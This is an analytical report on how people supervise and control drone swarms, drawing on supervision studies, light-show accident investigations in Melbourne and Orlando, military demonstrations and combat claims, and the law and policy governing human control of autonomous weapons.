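Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload, but not how well the commanders understood the situation or how many of their orders were mistaken. They also didn't test newly trained commanders. Adams said in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research* that the work was a first step.

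Workload stayed manageable largely because the commanders let the dispatcher choose the robots. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the dispatcher's choices and had to select robots by hand. The study shows that a trained person can usually direct a very large group without being overloaded, but it can't show whether that person would notice if the software chose badly.

### What a supervisor can see and stop

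The OFFSET robots communicated over a mobile-phone network that needed a clear line of sight to the base station, and they lost contact inside buildings. The commander saw symbols at the robots' last reported positions. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use because the images were poor and the network had too little capacity.

During one network problem, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The commander, who later said, "We were flying blind," knew the map was wrong but kept giving orders.

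A more serious failure came on 17 November, in gusts of 45 kilometres per hour. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, and drones of one model began falling almost immediately. The display wasn't receiving position reports, and although the commander had the authority to stop the drones, he or she couldn't give orders until the connection was working again. The first attempt to recall the remaining drones of that model came at 13:37, six minutes after the launch.

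A stop order works only if somebody notices the problem, selects the right drones and gets a message through to them. *GURU* mentions another DARPA programme, CODE, in which one commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Drones that carry on in these conditions have navigated and coordinated successfully. But a commander without a link can't see what they are doing or change their orders, so the only control left is the limits that people set beforehand.

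### Approval in three seconds

Requiring a person to approve each important action may give that person little control if they have only three seconds per request, as in the earlier example of twenty requests a minute. Xu and colleagues allowed about five seconds just for a pilot to understand a drone's situation before taking over. At that rate, a person who did nothing else could consider twelve requests a minute, or eight while staying under the 70% limit.

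The OFFSET commanders sometimes worked faster than that. On the visitors' day, one of them issued 14 orders in about a minute, or about one every four seconds. However, the commander had begun preparing orders a few minutes earlier and was carrying out their own plan, which is a different task from checking somebody else's proposals. Nobody scored the quality of the orders.

Cummings and Mitchell warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what software proposes. They consider it a significant problem when software has more authority, especially in unusual situations, because a supervisor who has lost track of events may be unable to tell whether the software is working correctly. The pilots in Xu's study relied more on the software as the fleet grew, but the experiment didn't test whether they would reject bad advice, so it doesn't show that they relied on it too much.

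Neither the OFFSET study nor *FleetScape* measured the quality of three-second approvals. To do so, researchers would have to mix known errors into the requests and count how many the supervisor rejects. Overall accuracy would be misleading, because if one request in twenty is wrong, a person who approves everything is right 95% of the time without catching any errors.

A human supervisor can catch robots' mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in which one person supervised robots exploring tunnels. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but at its first field event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes misidentified objects or reported the wrong location. Human checking is therefore useful if the supervisor has the information to spot errors and the time to check.

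Vetoing actions takes a supervisor less work than approving them, but its failures are more dangerous when the supervisor is busy. In the earlier example with five drones, the average wait for the operator's attention was 19 seconds. If the software waited only ten seconds for an objection before acting, many actions would go ahead before the operator had looked at them.

Two pilots in Xu's study suggested controlling drones in groups, for example by the building they are inspecting. If twenty requests in a minute become four group requests, the supervisor has 15 seconds for each. But each approval then covers five drones, so a mistake affecting only one is easier to miss.

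### Giving orders by voice

Giving orders by voice may be quicker than drawing areas and selecting drones on a display. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a six-month contest for software that lets people direct drone swarms by voice. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* reports a prize of $100 million.

Most public information about the AI companies' involvement comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI partnered with two defence companies chosen to compete. Two sources said that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

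The evidence about Google is somewhat stronger. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that the company withdrew on 11 February, although its submission had been successful. Bloomberg saw records that refer to an internal ethics review before the withdrawal. *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), also from Bloomberg, cites unnamed sources who said Anthropic had submitted a proposal too. Bloomberg also named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors, but Samaa TV notes that Reuters could not verify this and that neither the companies nor the Pentagon's innovation unit had issued a statement.

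Software that only translates a commander's orders into instructions for drones can still change what a swarm does. Suppose a commander says, "Search the north bank, but stay away from the school." The software has to recognise the words, find the bank and the school on a map, turn the order into a search area with a forbidden zone, and choose the drones. If it misses the second half of the order, the drones will fly over the school even though they follow their instructions correctly. If each of the four steps succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, about one order in thirteen goes wrong.

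OFFSET had a similar problem, though speech recognition wasn't involved. The dispatcher treated real and simulated drones alike, and when people meant an order only for simulated drones, the order it received didn't include that restriction. The order could therefore also launch real drones from the staging area, where the safety crew might be standing. The commander had to select the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could be dangerous.

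A commander can catch some of these errors if the display first shows the search area, forbidden zones and selected drones, based on the actual instructions the drones will receive. If the software only repeats the commander's sentence, the commander can't tell whether it produced the right instructions. Checking the display takes time, which reduces the advantage of speaking, and a hurried commander may skip it. A button is better for an order to stop because it doesn't rely on the software understanding a shout.

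## Accident reports, demonstrations and use in war

At a public light show, one pilot is responsible for hundreds of drones near a crowd, so a mistake can injure people. In most studies of supervision, a mistake only lowers a score. When some of the drones at a show fall, investigators can compare flight logs with video and question the crew. Light-show accidents are therefore the best-documented failures of large drone groups outside a test site.

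Military claims are rarely checked this way. Some rest on an official statement, some on journalists' reporting, and some only on the manufacturer's word. An event can also be good evidence for one claim but hardly any for another.

### Docklands, July 2023

On the evening of 14 July 2023, Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne before a football match. Within three minutes, most were falling into the water, and the company lost 427. The fullest account is *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Its investigators had a recording of the control computer's screen, footage from six security cameras and the manufacturer's analysis of the flight data.

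Each drone weighed 725 grams, followed its own stored path and passed as close as 1.5 metres to its neighbours. The drones had no sensors to detect each other, so only precise positions and timing kept them apart. A receiver on the ground sent corrections that improved the accuracy of their GPS positions from several metres to centimetres.

The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour. The wind had been well above that the night before, so the crew had cut a test flight down to ten drones hovering at ten metres. On the day of the show, the crew's last ground reading, taken 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that they hadn't measured the wind at the altitude of the show. The current version of the company's wind plan included the option of sending up a single drone first to measure it, but the pilot didn't know this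 and no checklist mentioned it.

Much of the investigation concerns why the pilot launched anyway. A boat's mast stood in the swarm's path, so the pilot had to move the show with a software function that was new to them. A colleague helped by phone, and the move took 18 of the last 30 minutes. The ATSB estimates that someone who knew the function and the site would have needed about five minutes. The copilot was out of practice, so the pilot also did some of the copilot's work, including talking to the client.

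Cancelling would also have been awkward. The port authority had allowed 15 minutes for a 10-minute show, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot, who thought the conditions were suitable, was the company's chief remote pilot and normally outranked the pilot, though not on this flight. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, but a record of that length doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly one show in ten.

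| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:25 | The wind display reaches the limit of 8 m/s |
| 18:30:35 | The wind display shows 9.9 m/s |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm starts moving towards the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position, but hasn't selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone that still has a connection |
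| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot then switches off its motors |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | The control computer loses contact with almost 400 drones |
| 18:40:11 | The last working drone returns |

The control computer had been calculating the wind throughout, from the tilt of the drones and the speed of their motors, and it showed the highest value in a corner of the screen. The manufacturer had added this function in a recent software version. It had no alarm, and neither the pilot nor the copilot knew about it. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the wind reach the limit. They would have had 46 seconds to do so before the swarm set off.

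The displayed wind speed over the harbour rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. Drones from the upper layers dropped into the lower layers and hit other drones. At the worst moment, 397 drones were reporting that they were out of position.

The screen showed these errors in coloured boxes for each drone, which made it hard to see that they had a single cause. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, and now there were up to ten. A display designed to show shared causes would have replaced hundreds of boxes with one line about the wind.

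After the order to hold position, the drones sank into the water because their motors weren't strong enough to resist the wind and keep them in the air at the same time. By then, the pilot had no good alternative to holding position. The drones could not avoid one another, so calling them all back at once would probably have caused many collisions, and landing on the spot would have put them in the harbour.

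In the OFFSET study, a commander couldn't recall falling drones for six minutes because the connection had failed. The Docklands pilot got an order through 93 seconds after the launch command, but it made little difference. Authority to stop a swarm is much less useful if the drones have nowhere safe to stop.

The ATSB also considered spoofing, but the positions on the control screen matched the camera footage. It found no sign of hijacking either. The drones had received no unexplained commands, and hijacked drones would probably not have reported that they were out of position. Few accounts of drones in war cover alternative explanations like this.

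After the accident, the company began requiring two approved pilots at every show and testing the wind with single drones. It also set several points during the launch when the crew must decide whether to continue, and restricted outside contact with the crew at critical moments. The ATSB recommended that the company make sure its pilots understand software changes, and that the manufacturer add a wind alarm. The manufacturer replied that an alarm was technically possible and that it was considering one.

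Spare drones would not have helped, because the wind affected the whole group at once. The company owned another 600 or so, but they had the same wind limit.

### Orlando, December 2024

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements set out 500 drones for a Christmas show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The sky was clear and the wind was light, at about three metres per second. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, says that about five drones would not accept the launch data. The crew restarted the whole fleet minutes before the show and removed two drones that still had faults.

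The layers of drones rose unevenly at take-off. As the drones moved to form the first picture, some collided and fell. One, weighing about a kilogram, hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

Incorrect settings caused the accident. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports from the final investigation that the pilot had placed the show's centre about five metres from its correct position, and the software then assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The show was also turned by about seven degrees, an error that grows towards the edges and moves a point 100 metres from the centre by 12 metres. The misalignment brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. When the pilot adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The preliminary report adds that the crew had never sent out the file with the final flight paths.

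The same mistakes weakened the protection against falling drones. Sky Elements used a geofence, a boundary on the map that its drones must not cross. Because the show was rotated, part of the fence was too close to the audience. Twelve days earlier, the company had also cut the fence's buffer from five metres to one, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, which reduced the safety margin. The flight plan and the fence, which engineers often treat as separate safeguards, both depended on one person entering the right settings on one computer.

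A fence can also fail to protect people when it is in the right place. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), the drone that hit the boy climbed to 42 metres, hovered, and descended at up to 106 kilometres per hour after an impact. It then crossed the fence, and its last recorded speed was about 72 kilometres per hour. A fence can make a drone cut its motors, but the drone can keep moving sideways as it falls. If it loses power at a height of 40 metres while moving sideways at ten metres per second, it lands almost 30 metres further on, ignoring air resistance.

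The sources differ on how many drones failed. According to the preliminary report, the company recovered about 42, the police recovered one, and five probably fell into the lake, for a total of about 48. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the pilot lost control of 43, which matches the number recovered. Both counts are about a tenth of the drones in the show.

The Orlando pilot let the remaining drones continue, and they finished and landed safely. He told investigators that pausing the show and recovering the drones in mid-air would have been more dangerous. His decision was the opposite of the one at Docklands, but the two outcomes don't show that continuing is better. In Orlando, the collisions were over and the remaining drones were flying normally, while at Docklands the wind was still getting stronger. Continuing in Orlando was also risky because the whole show was still too close to the audience,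 which the pilot apparently didn't know.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, suspended a remote pilot's licence for several safety violations at the show. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site, but also found that the company had no formal process for a second person to check the settings. FOX 35 Orlando reports that Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent checks and larger safety zones, and locks the flight settings.

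The NTSB's investigation was only partly independent of the company. NTSB staff didn't travel to the scene, and some early findings, such as the seven-degree turn, came from the company's own review of the logs. However, the NTSB's laboratory received memory cards from the recovered drones, so investigators had data to check the company's account against.

### What light shows leave open

Some failures in a show affect only one drone. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2025), describe a drone of the Orlando type that left its formation and climbed to 196 metres. Vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had upset its estimates of position and height, so it calculated that it was sinking and applied more thrust. It left its geofence, cut its motors and fell into a hedge 50 metres outside the area the operator had kept clear. The fault did not spread because the other drones did not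 receive or use its position. In a group that shares positions, its neighbours might have used its false height to correct their own.

The Docklands and Orlando drones weren't swarms in the strict sense, because they didn't respond to one another. The accidents are strong evidence about causes that affect any large group, such as wind, a wrong setting on a shared computer and a pilot in a hurry. They don't show how well a group can react to losses, since these groups had no way to react.

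A reactive swarm would probably have done better in Orlando. The paths crossed in light wind, and a rule that keeps neighbours apart could have prevented many of the collisions, as it did in Horaira's simulations. Such a rule would have helped much less at Docklands, because a drone already using all its power against the wind can't also move out of a neighbour's way. It would have been more useful there for the swarm to detect that half its drones were out of position and turn back before reaching the stronger wind. To do that, it would need a rule for recognising a common cause, separate from any rule for closing gaps.

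Accident reports also can't give a failure rate, because investigators examine the flights that go wrong, and nobody in these cases counted the others. The Orlando pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. Some accidents are also documented better than others. The Vivid Sydney festival cancelled its drone show in 2026 after a crash. In Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*, a witness describes "cascading failures" and drones landing within metres of people. A bystander can report what fell and where, but investigators need logs to tell whether one drone brought down the next, as "cascading" implies, or the same wind brought down all of them.

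### Demonstrations

Unlike the light shows, a demonstration can show drones reacting to one another. But its organisers choose the conditions and decide what to publish.

The best-known case is the Perdix test of October 2016, in which three US Navy jets released 103 small drones over California. The US Department of Defense announced the test the following January and said the drones had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and "self-healing". It also said the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left.

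Officials reported the number of drones and their release from the jets, and video supports both. The self-healing claim is also official, but the announcement didn't include how many drones were lost, why they were lost, or any measure of how the others responded. A swarm can "heal" after a crash, after a planned departure, or after someone marks a drone as missing in software. These differ greatly in difficulty, and the announcement didn't specify which happened. It is therefore good evidence that a hundred drones can fly as a coordinated group, but it does little to show that such a group can survive losses.

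The loss was clearer, though mild, in a trial near Delhi in June 2026. Drones divided an area among themselves for a simulated search, and when one had to return to base with a low battery, the others took over its share. Rediff's account comes from the two companies involved, Tashi Network, which makes the coordination software, and DroneVerse, which supplies drones.

A drone with a low battery can signal that it is leaving, so the search as described didn't test the harder problem of a drone failing without warning. The companies also claim that their drones can continue when some lose their connection, but the account gives no details of a test of this.

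The site covered 20,000 square metres. If it was square, the drones on it were never more than 200 metres apart, so their radios may seldom have needed to relay messages. Tashi's chief executive, Amar Bedi, contrasted the trial with systems that fail when someone jams the link to their controller. Rediff describes no jamming during the trial, and doesn't give the number of drones or any measurement of how quickly or completely they covered the gap. The claim that the trial succeeded comes from the maker, but it is plausible, since dividing a search area after an announced departure is fairly simple.

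A second scenario in the same trial simulated an attack. Drones searched for a target, reported it and requested approval from a human operator, then coordinated the rest themselves. The companies don't say in their account whether an approval still holds when another drone takes over the attack.

Armed forces also use the word "swarm" for experiments whose main achievement is communication. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a system that let British, American and Australian swarms exchange information as the greatest success of AWE26, a 2026 trial. Exchanging information is useful for allies that want to fly together, but it isn't evidence that any of the swarms could replace a lost member.

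The outdoor flight by Liu and colleagues is still better evidence for that claim than any of these demonstrations, although it involved only three drones. They reported how many drones flew, which one they removed, and where the other two went.

### Group control in Ukraine

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes a system that a battalion known as the Da Vinci Wolves uses to deliver cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones don't collide. The drones take off one after another and fly to the chosen point without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the mission.

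The ministry says deliveries doubled within a month. It gives no figures for either month, and the increase could partly reflect better weather, more drones or greater demand.

Still, such a system could plausibly double a pilot's output. Suppose a delivery flight takes 20 minutes and the pilot flies only the last three minutes by hand. If the drones arrive at least three minutes apart, one pilot could guide six of them in the time that one used to take, but would be busy 90% of the time. With four drones, the pilot would be busy 60% of the time, under the 70% limit from the supervision studies. Launching the drones one after another helps space out their arrivals.

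None of this requires the drones to exchange positions. The software could calculate all the routes before take-off, as a light-show designer does, and the drones could follow them without reacting to one another. The ministry writes that secure communications help the drones keep their orientation under jamming, but doesn't explain whether the signals come from other drones or from stations on the ground. From this description, the system controls the drones as a group, but it's unclear whether they are a swarm.

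The ministry also overstates the drones' resistance to electronic warfare by calling them "invulnerable". Flying without GPS removes one weakness, but if the drones need radio to keep their orientation and the operator needs it to take over at the end, jamming the radio link could still stop a delivery. An outside evaluator would want to test how well the link resists jamming.

The system's human operator chooses the destination and flies the final approach, when the drone is closest to people on the ground. That is more control than many accounts of autonomous drones suggest.

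The Ukrainian company Sine Engineering promotes a similar system, Pasika ("apiary"), which lets one operator manage several drones and take over each in turn. Like the ministry's system, it saves pilots' time whether or not the drones cooperate. Most of the information about its performance in combat comes from the company.

Another Ukrainian company, Swarmer, makes software that lets drones operate more like a swarm in the strict sense. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used it in more than a hundred operations. A typical group had three drones, one to scout and two to drop small bombs. People set the target area, and the drones worked out among themselves when each would strike. The company had tested the software with up to 25 drones. It has said that a person must approve a strike.

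This account comes from journalists who spoke to the company and to soldiers, so it is stronger evidence than an advertisement, but much of it is unchecked. The reported messages concern timing and tasks, which doesn't establish that the drones measured their distances to one another or corrected each other's positions. A group of three is also a limited test of resilience. If the scout crashes, the two bombers can't divide up its work unless they carry suitable cameras. The tests with 25 drones are better evidence of the company's ambitions than of what soldiers use.

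### Russia, Gaza and Libya

Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured Russian V2U attack drones and reported in 2025 that they carried a small Nvidia computer and could navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. It also said the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

A wreck is good evidence of what a drone carried, including whether its computer was powerful enough to recognise vehicles and perhaps which software was on it. It can't show what a person had told the drone to attack, or whether someone was watching through its camera and could intervene. The agency also belongs to one side in the war, although others could check its description of the parts.

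The evidence that V2Us fly as a swarm is weaker. Ukrainian observers reported small groups with wings painted in different colours, and suggested that the drones use the colours to recognise one another. That would be a simple way to coordinate without radio, like the ultraviolet lights in the desert experiment. But the paint could also help ground crews sort their drones. Finding out which explanation is right would require the drones' software, or footage of one drone changing course because another did.

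Israel reportedly used a drone swarm to find, identify and attack Hamas fighters in Gaza in May 2021. New Scientist described it that summer as the first combat use of a swarm guided by artificial intelligence. The number of drones in each group, the messages they exchanged and the point at which a person approved an attack are not public. Without these details, it is unclear whether this was a swarm in the strict sense or several drones that shared a control system and information about the battlefield.

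A 2020 case from Libya is often cited as the first attack by an autonomous weapon. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and other weapons had pursued retreating forces there. The panel listed the Turkish-made Kargu-2 among these weapons and described such systems as programmed to attack without a data link to their operator.

The panel was independent, but its claims do not all carry equal weight. It found that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and said the weapon was capable of attacking without a link. It did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose a person without human approval, or identify anyone killed that way. The maker has said that an operator has to authorise an attack. The panel also did not describe Kargu-2s exchanging positions or replacing a lost drone, so the case is relevant to the debate about autonomous targeting but is not evidence about swarms.

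| Case | Drones per group | Did they exchange positions? | What people decided | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo flights | Not stated | Not stated | Destination and final approach | Official statement |
| Pasika | Several | Not established | When to take over each drone | Maker's assertion |
| Swarmer | Typically three | They exchanged messages, but positions are not established | Target area and approval to strike | Journalists' reporting |
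| V2U | Small groups | Perhaps saw one another by camera | Not established | Official statement by the opposing side, partly based on wrecks |
| Gaza, 2021 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Journalists' reporting |
| Libya, 2020 | No group described | No evidence | Disputed | UN panel for the weapon's presence, no documented autonomous attack |

No independent investigator has published flight logs for any of these cases. A swarm may well have lost a drone in combat and carried on, but no public record like the one from Docklands lets others check how the remaining drones responded.

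Sightings, such as the disputed "jellyfish" over Iran, are weaker evidence than any of these reports. Even if everyone agreed that the shape was made of drones, an observer would see only that they moved together, as drones in a light show also do. The sighting could become useful evidence if somebody recovered a drone, recorded its radio signals, or filmed one drone falling out and others filling its place.

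## What existing rules require of human control

No treaty has a rule specifically for drone swarms. A swarm attack in war comes under the general law of armed conflict, which governments wrote with human commanders and gunners in mind. Treaties bind the states that join them. Customary law, meaning practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law, also binds states that haven't joined a treaty. A defence ministry's policy binds only its own staff, and the ministry can change it. Draft treaties and UN General Assembly resolutions that call for new rules don't bind states.

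### The law that applies to every attack

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel haven't joined it, but its three main principles on attacks are also customary law.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Whether a target is lawful can change from moment to moment. A farmhouse is a military objective while soldiers fire from it, and usually stops being one when they leave. Attackers may not target soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

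Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula converts one into the other, so a commander has to weigh them.

People who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions to protect civilians. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

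### When another drone takes over an attack

In the earlier example, a drone fails after a person has approved its attack on a vehicle, and a replacement arrives two minutes later. The law doesn't tie an approval to a particular aircraft, so the change of drone is not a problem in itself, but the facts on which the person based the approval may have changed by then.

Suppose the weapon endangers anyone within 50 metres, and the commander approved the attack because no civilians were that close. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 168 metres in two minutes. To be sure that nobody could walk into danger before the second drone arrived, the commander would have needed to confirm that there were no civilians within 218 metres. A car could come from much further away.

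The second drone also has to find the same vehicle. If its position estimate is off by 60 metres and two similar trucks are parked 40 metres apart, it may attack the truck nobody approved.

If the first drone failed without reporting back, it may already have hit the vehicle. A second attack would then bring little military advantage, and it could kill wounded soldiers or the medics treating them.

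Whether the human decision covers the new assignment depends largely on what the person approved:

| Approval | Does it cover the replacement? |
|---|---|
| This drone may attack this vehicle | No, a person has to decide again |
| Any drone in the group may attack this vehicle within three minutes | Yes, as long as the facts the person relied on still hold |
| The group may attack any armoured vehicle in this area for an hour | Yes, but no person has judged this particular vehicle |

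Additional Protocol I doesn't prescribe any of these forms. The broadest would be very hard to justify in a town, but it could be lawful in an empty desert, where a commander can reasonably expect every armoured vehicle to be a military objective for the next hour and no civilians to be near it.

The duty to call off an attack is harder to apply when jamming has cut the link to the drone. The drone's camera may pick up an ambulance beside the vehicle, but no person can see the image. On a narrow reading, nobody has broken the duty, because the danger never became clear to anyone who could act. On a stricter reading, the commander failed earlier, by using a weapon that nobody could recall in a place where civilians were likely to appear. The stricter reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because under the narrow one a commander could avoid the duty by choosing a weapon with no link.

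### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. States don't have to publish these reviews or let outsiders check them. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing a swarm first have to decide what counts as the weapon. Twenty drones with a satellite fix may locate a target to within two metres, while the five left after a series of losses may be tens of metres off. A review of a single drone, or of only the complete group, would miss this difference. The lawyers would also need test results for damaged groups, and could then set conditions, such as a position error above which the drones must not attack.

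Article 36 also doesn't define how much an existing weapon must change before it counts as new. This matters for a learned policy because retraining can make earlier test results out of date. If a swarm's software changes every week and each review takes ten days, lawyers will still be reviewing one version when the next comes into use.

In a memo of 28 September, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a ten-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. The ten days start once the reviewers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth also told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that he issued a corrected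 version of the memo in November.

### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that these systems be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Breaking Defense reported that when the department released the text, one of its officials said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive leaves unclear what level of judgment is appropriate and who decides.

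The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some defensive autonomous weapons, such as supervised systems that protect deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people.

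If an operator marks five vehicles and the swarm works out which drone attacks which vehicle, including after a loss, the swarm is semi-autonomous because a person chose all the targets. It is autonomous if it finds the vehicles itself. The directive therefore doesn't require senior review of a swarm just because it is very good at replacing lost members.

Another provision, which applies more directly to a reassigned attack, requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A replacement drone that arrives too late would need that input, and if its link is jammed, it would have to stop. But this protects people only if somebody has set a time limit.

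The directive requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It sets no threshold for "substantially", so officials would have to judge whether a week of retraining counts as a substantial change. Its testing rules are clearer. A system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

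On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued for tighter definitions. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision, so the January 2023 text remains the current public version.

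The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A swarm that keeps attacking after its link fails would not meet this definition while it is out of contact, unless limits set beforehand count as control. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without federal knowledge and approval. Without that approval, a supplier can't switch off a swarm during a battle or stop one it knows to be faulty.

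### How firm these policies are

The directive is policy, so a later administration can weaken it without a vote in Congress. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The law would make the requirement harder to remove, but not more precise.

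Allied governments use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long an approval lasts or how many drones one person may supervise.

US doctrine is moving towards less direct control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting manual revised in April 2026. According to the manual, systems in which a person initiates actions will give way to ones in which AI initiates them and people monitor it, and the speed of war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both accounts may be accurate,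 since the official was describing current practice and the manual's passage concerns the future.

Policies can also be weak because staff don't follow them. GAO, the congressional auditor, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects about the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, nobody would know when a learning swarm had changed enough to need a new review.

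### The case for a treaty and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The restrictions would limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an attack, and require that a person be able to intervene. The Red Cross has argued since 2021 that commanders can't apply distinction or proportionality if they can't foresee what a weapon will hit. Software may also fail to recognise that a soldier is surrendering.

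The ban on unpredictable weapons would be the hardest part to apply to a swarm. Engineers may be able to predict what each drone will do in a given situation, but not what the group will do after losing half its members.

About 100 countries support binding rules. Their strongest argument is that existing law assumes human judgement but doesn't specify how much an attack needs. An army that studies each target for ten minutes and one that approves twenty targets a minute can both claim to comply. Shared limits would also reduce the pressure on armies to remove people from decisions in case their rivals might do so. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, argued that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

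The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal for binding rules. Governments that consider existing law sufficient argue that it already covers every weapon, so an attack that is illegal with a rifle is also illegal with a swarm. They can add that a ban might rule out precise weapons that would spare civilians. The scope of a ban would also be hard to define, because countries have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, since a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without any visible change.

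Verification is a serious objection to a treaty, though it applies equally to a voluntary agreement. Existing law already applies, but it doesn't settle how long an approval remains valid when another drone takes over. A treaty would help only if it set specific limits, because requiring "appropriate" human control would leave that question open.

The positions of several European states are less clear. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also describes European and NATO states in general, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. A country can be open to a protocol and still prefer something weaker, so the report doesn't show how these countries would vote on a finished text.

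### Where the UN talks stand

Large majorities in the General Assembly have repeatedly called for progress. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. In December 2025, 164 voted for another, but the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against it. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

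The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, any of which can block a decision. Its group of experts has worked for years on a draft text. The 2025 version describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of one or more weapons and other technical components that can select and attack a target without human intervention. That description could cover a swarm without naming it, but negotiators would have to settle whether limits apply to each drone or to the whole group. For example, if each system were limited to two attacks, a group of twenty drones could make two attacks if it counted as one system, or forty if each drone counted separately.

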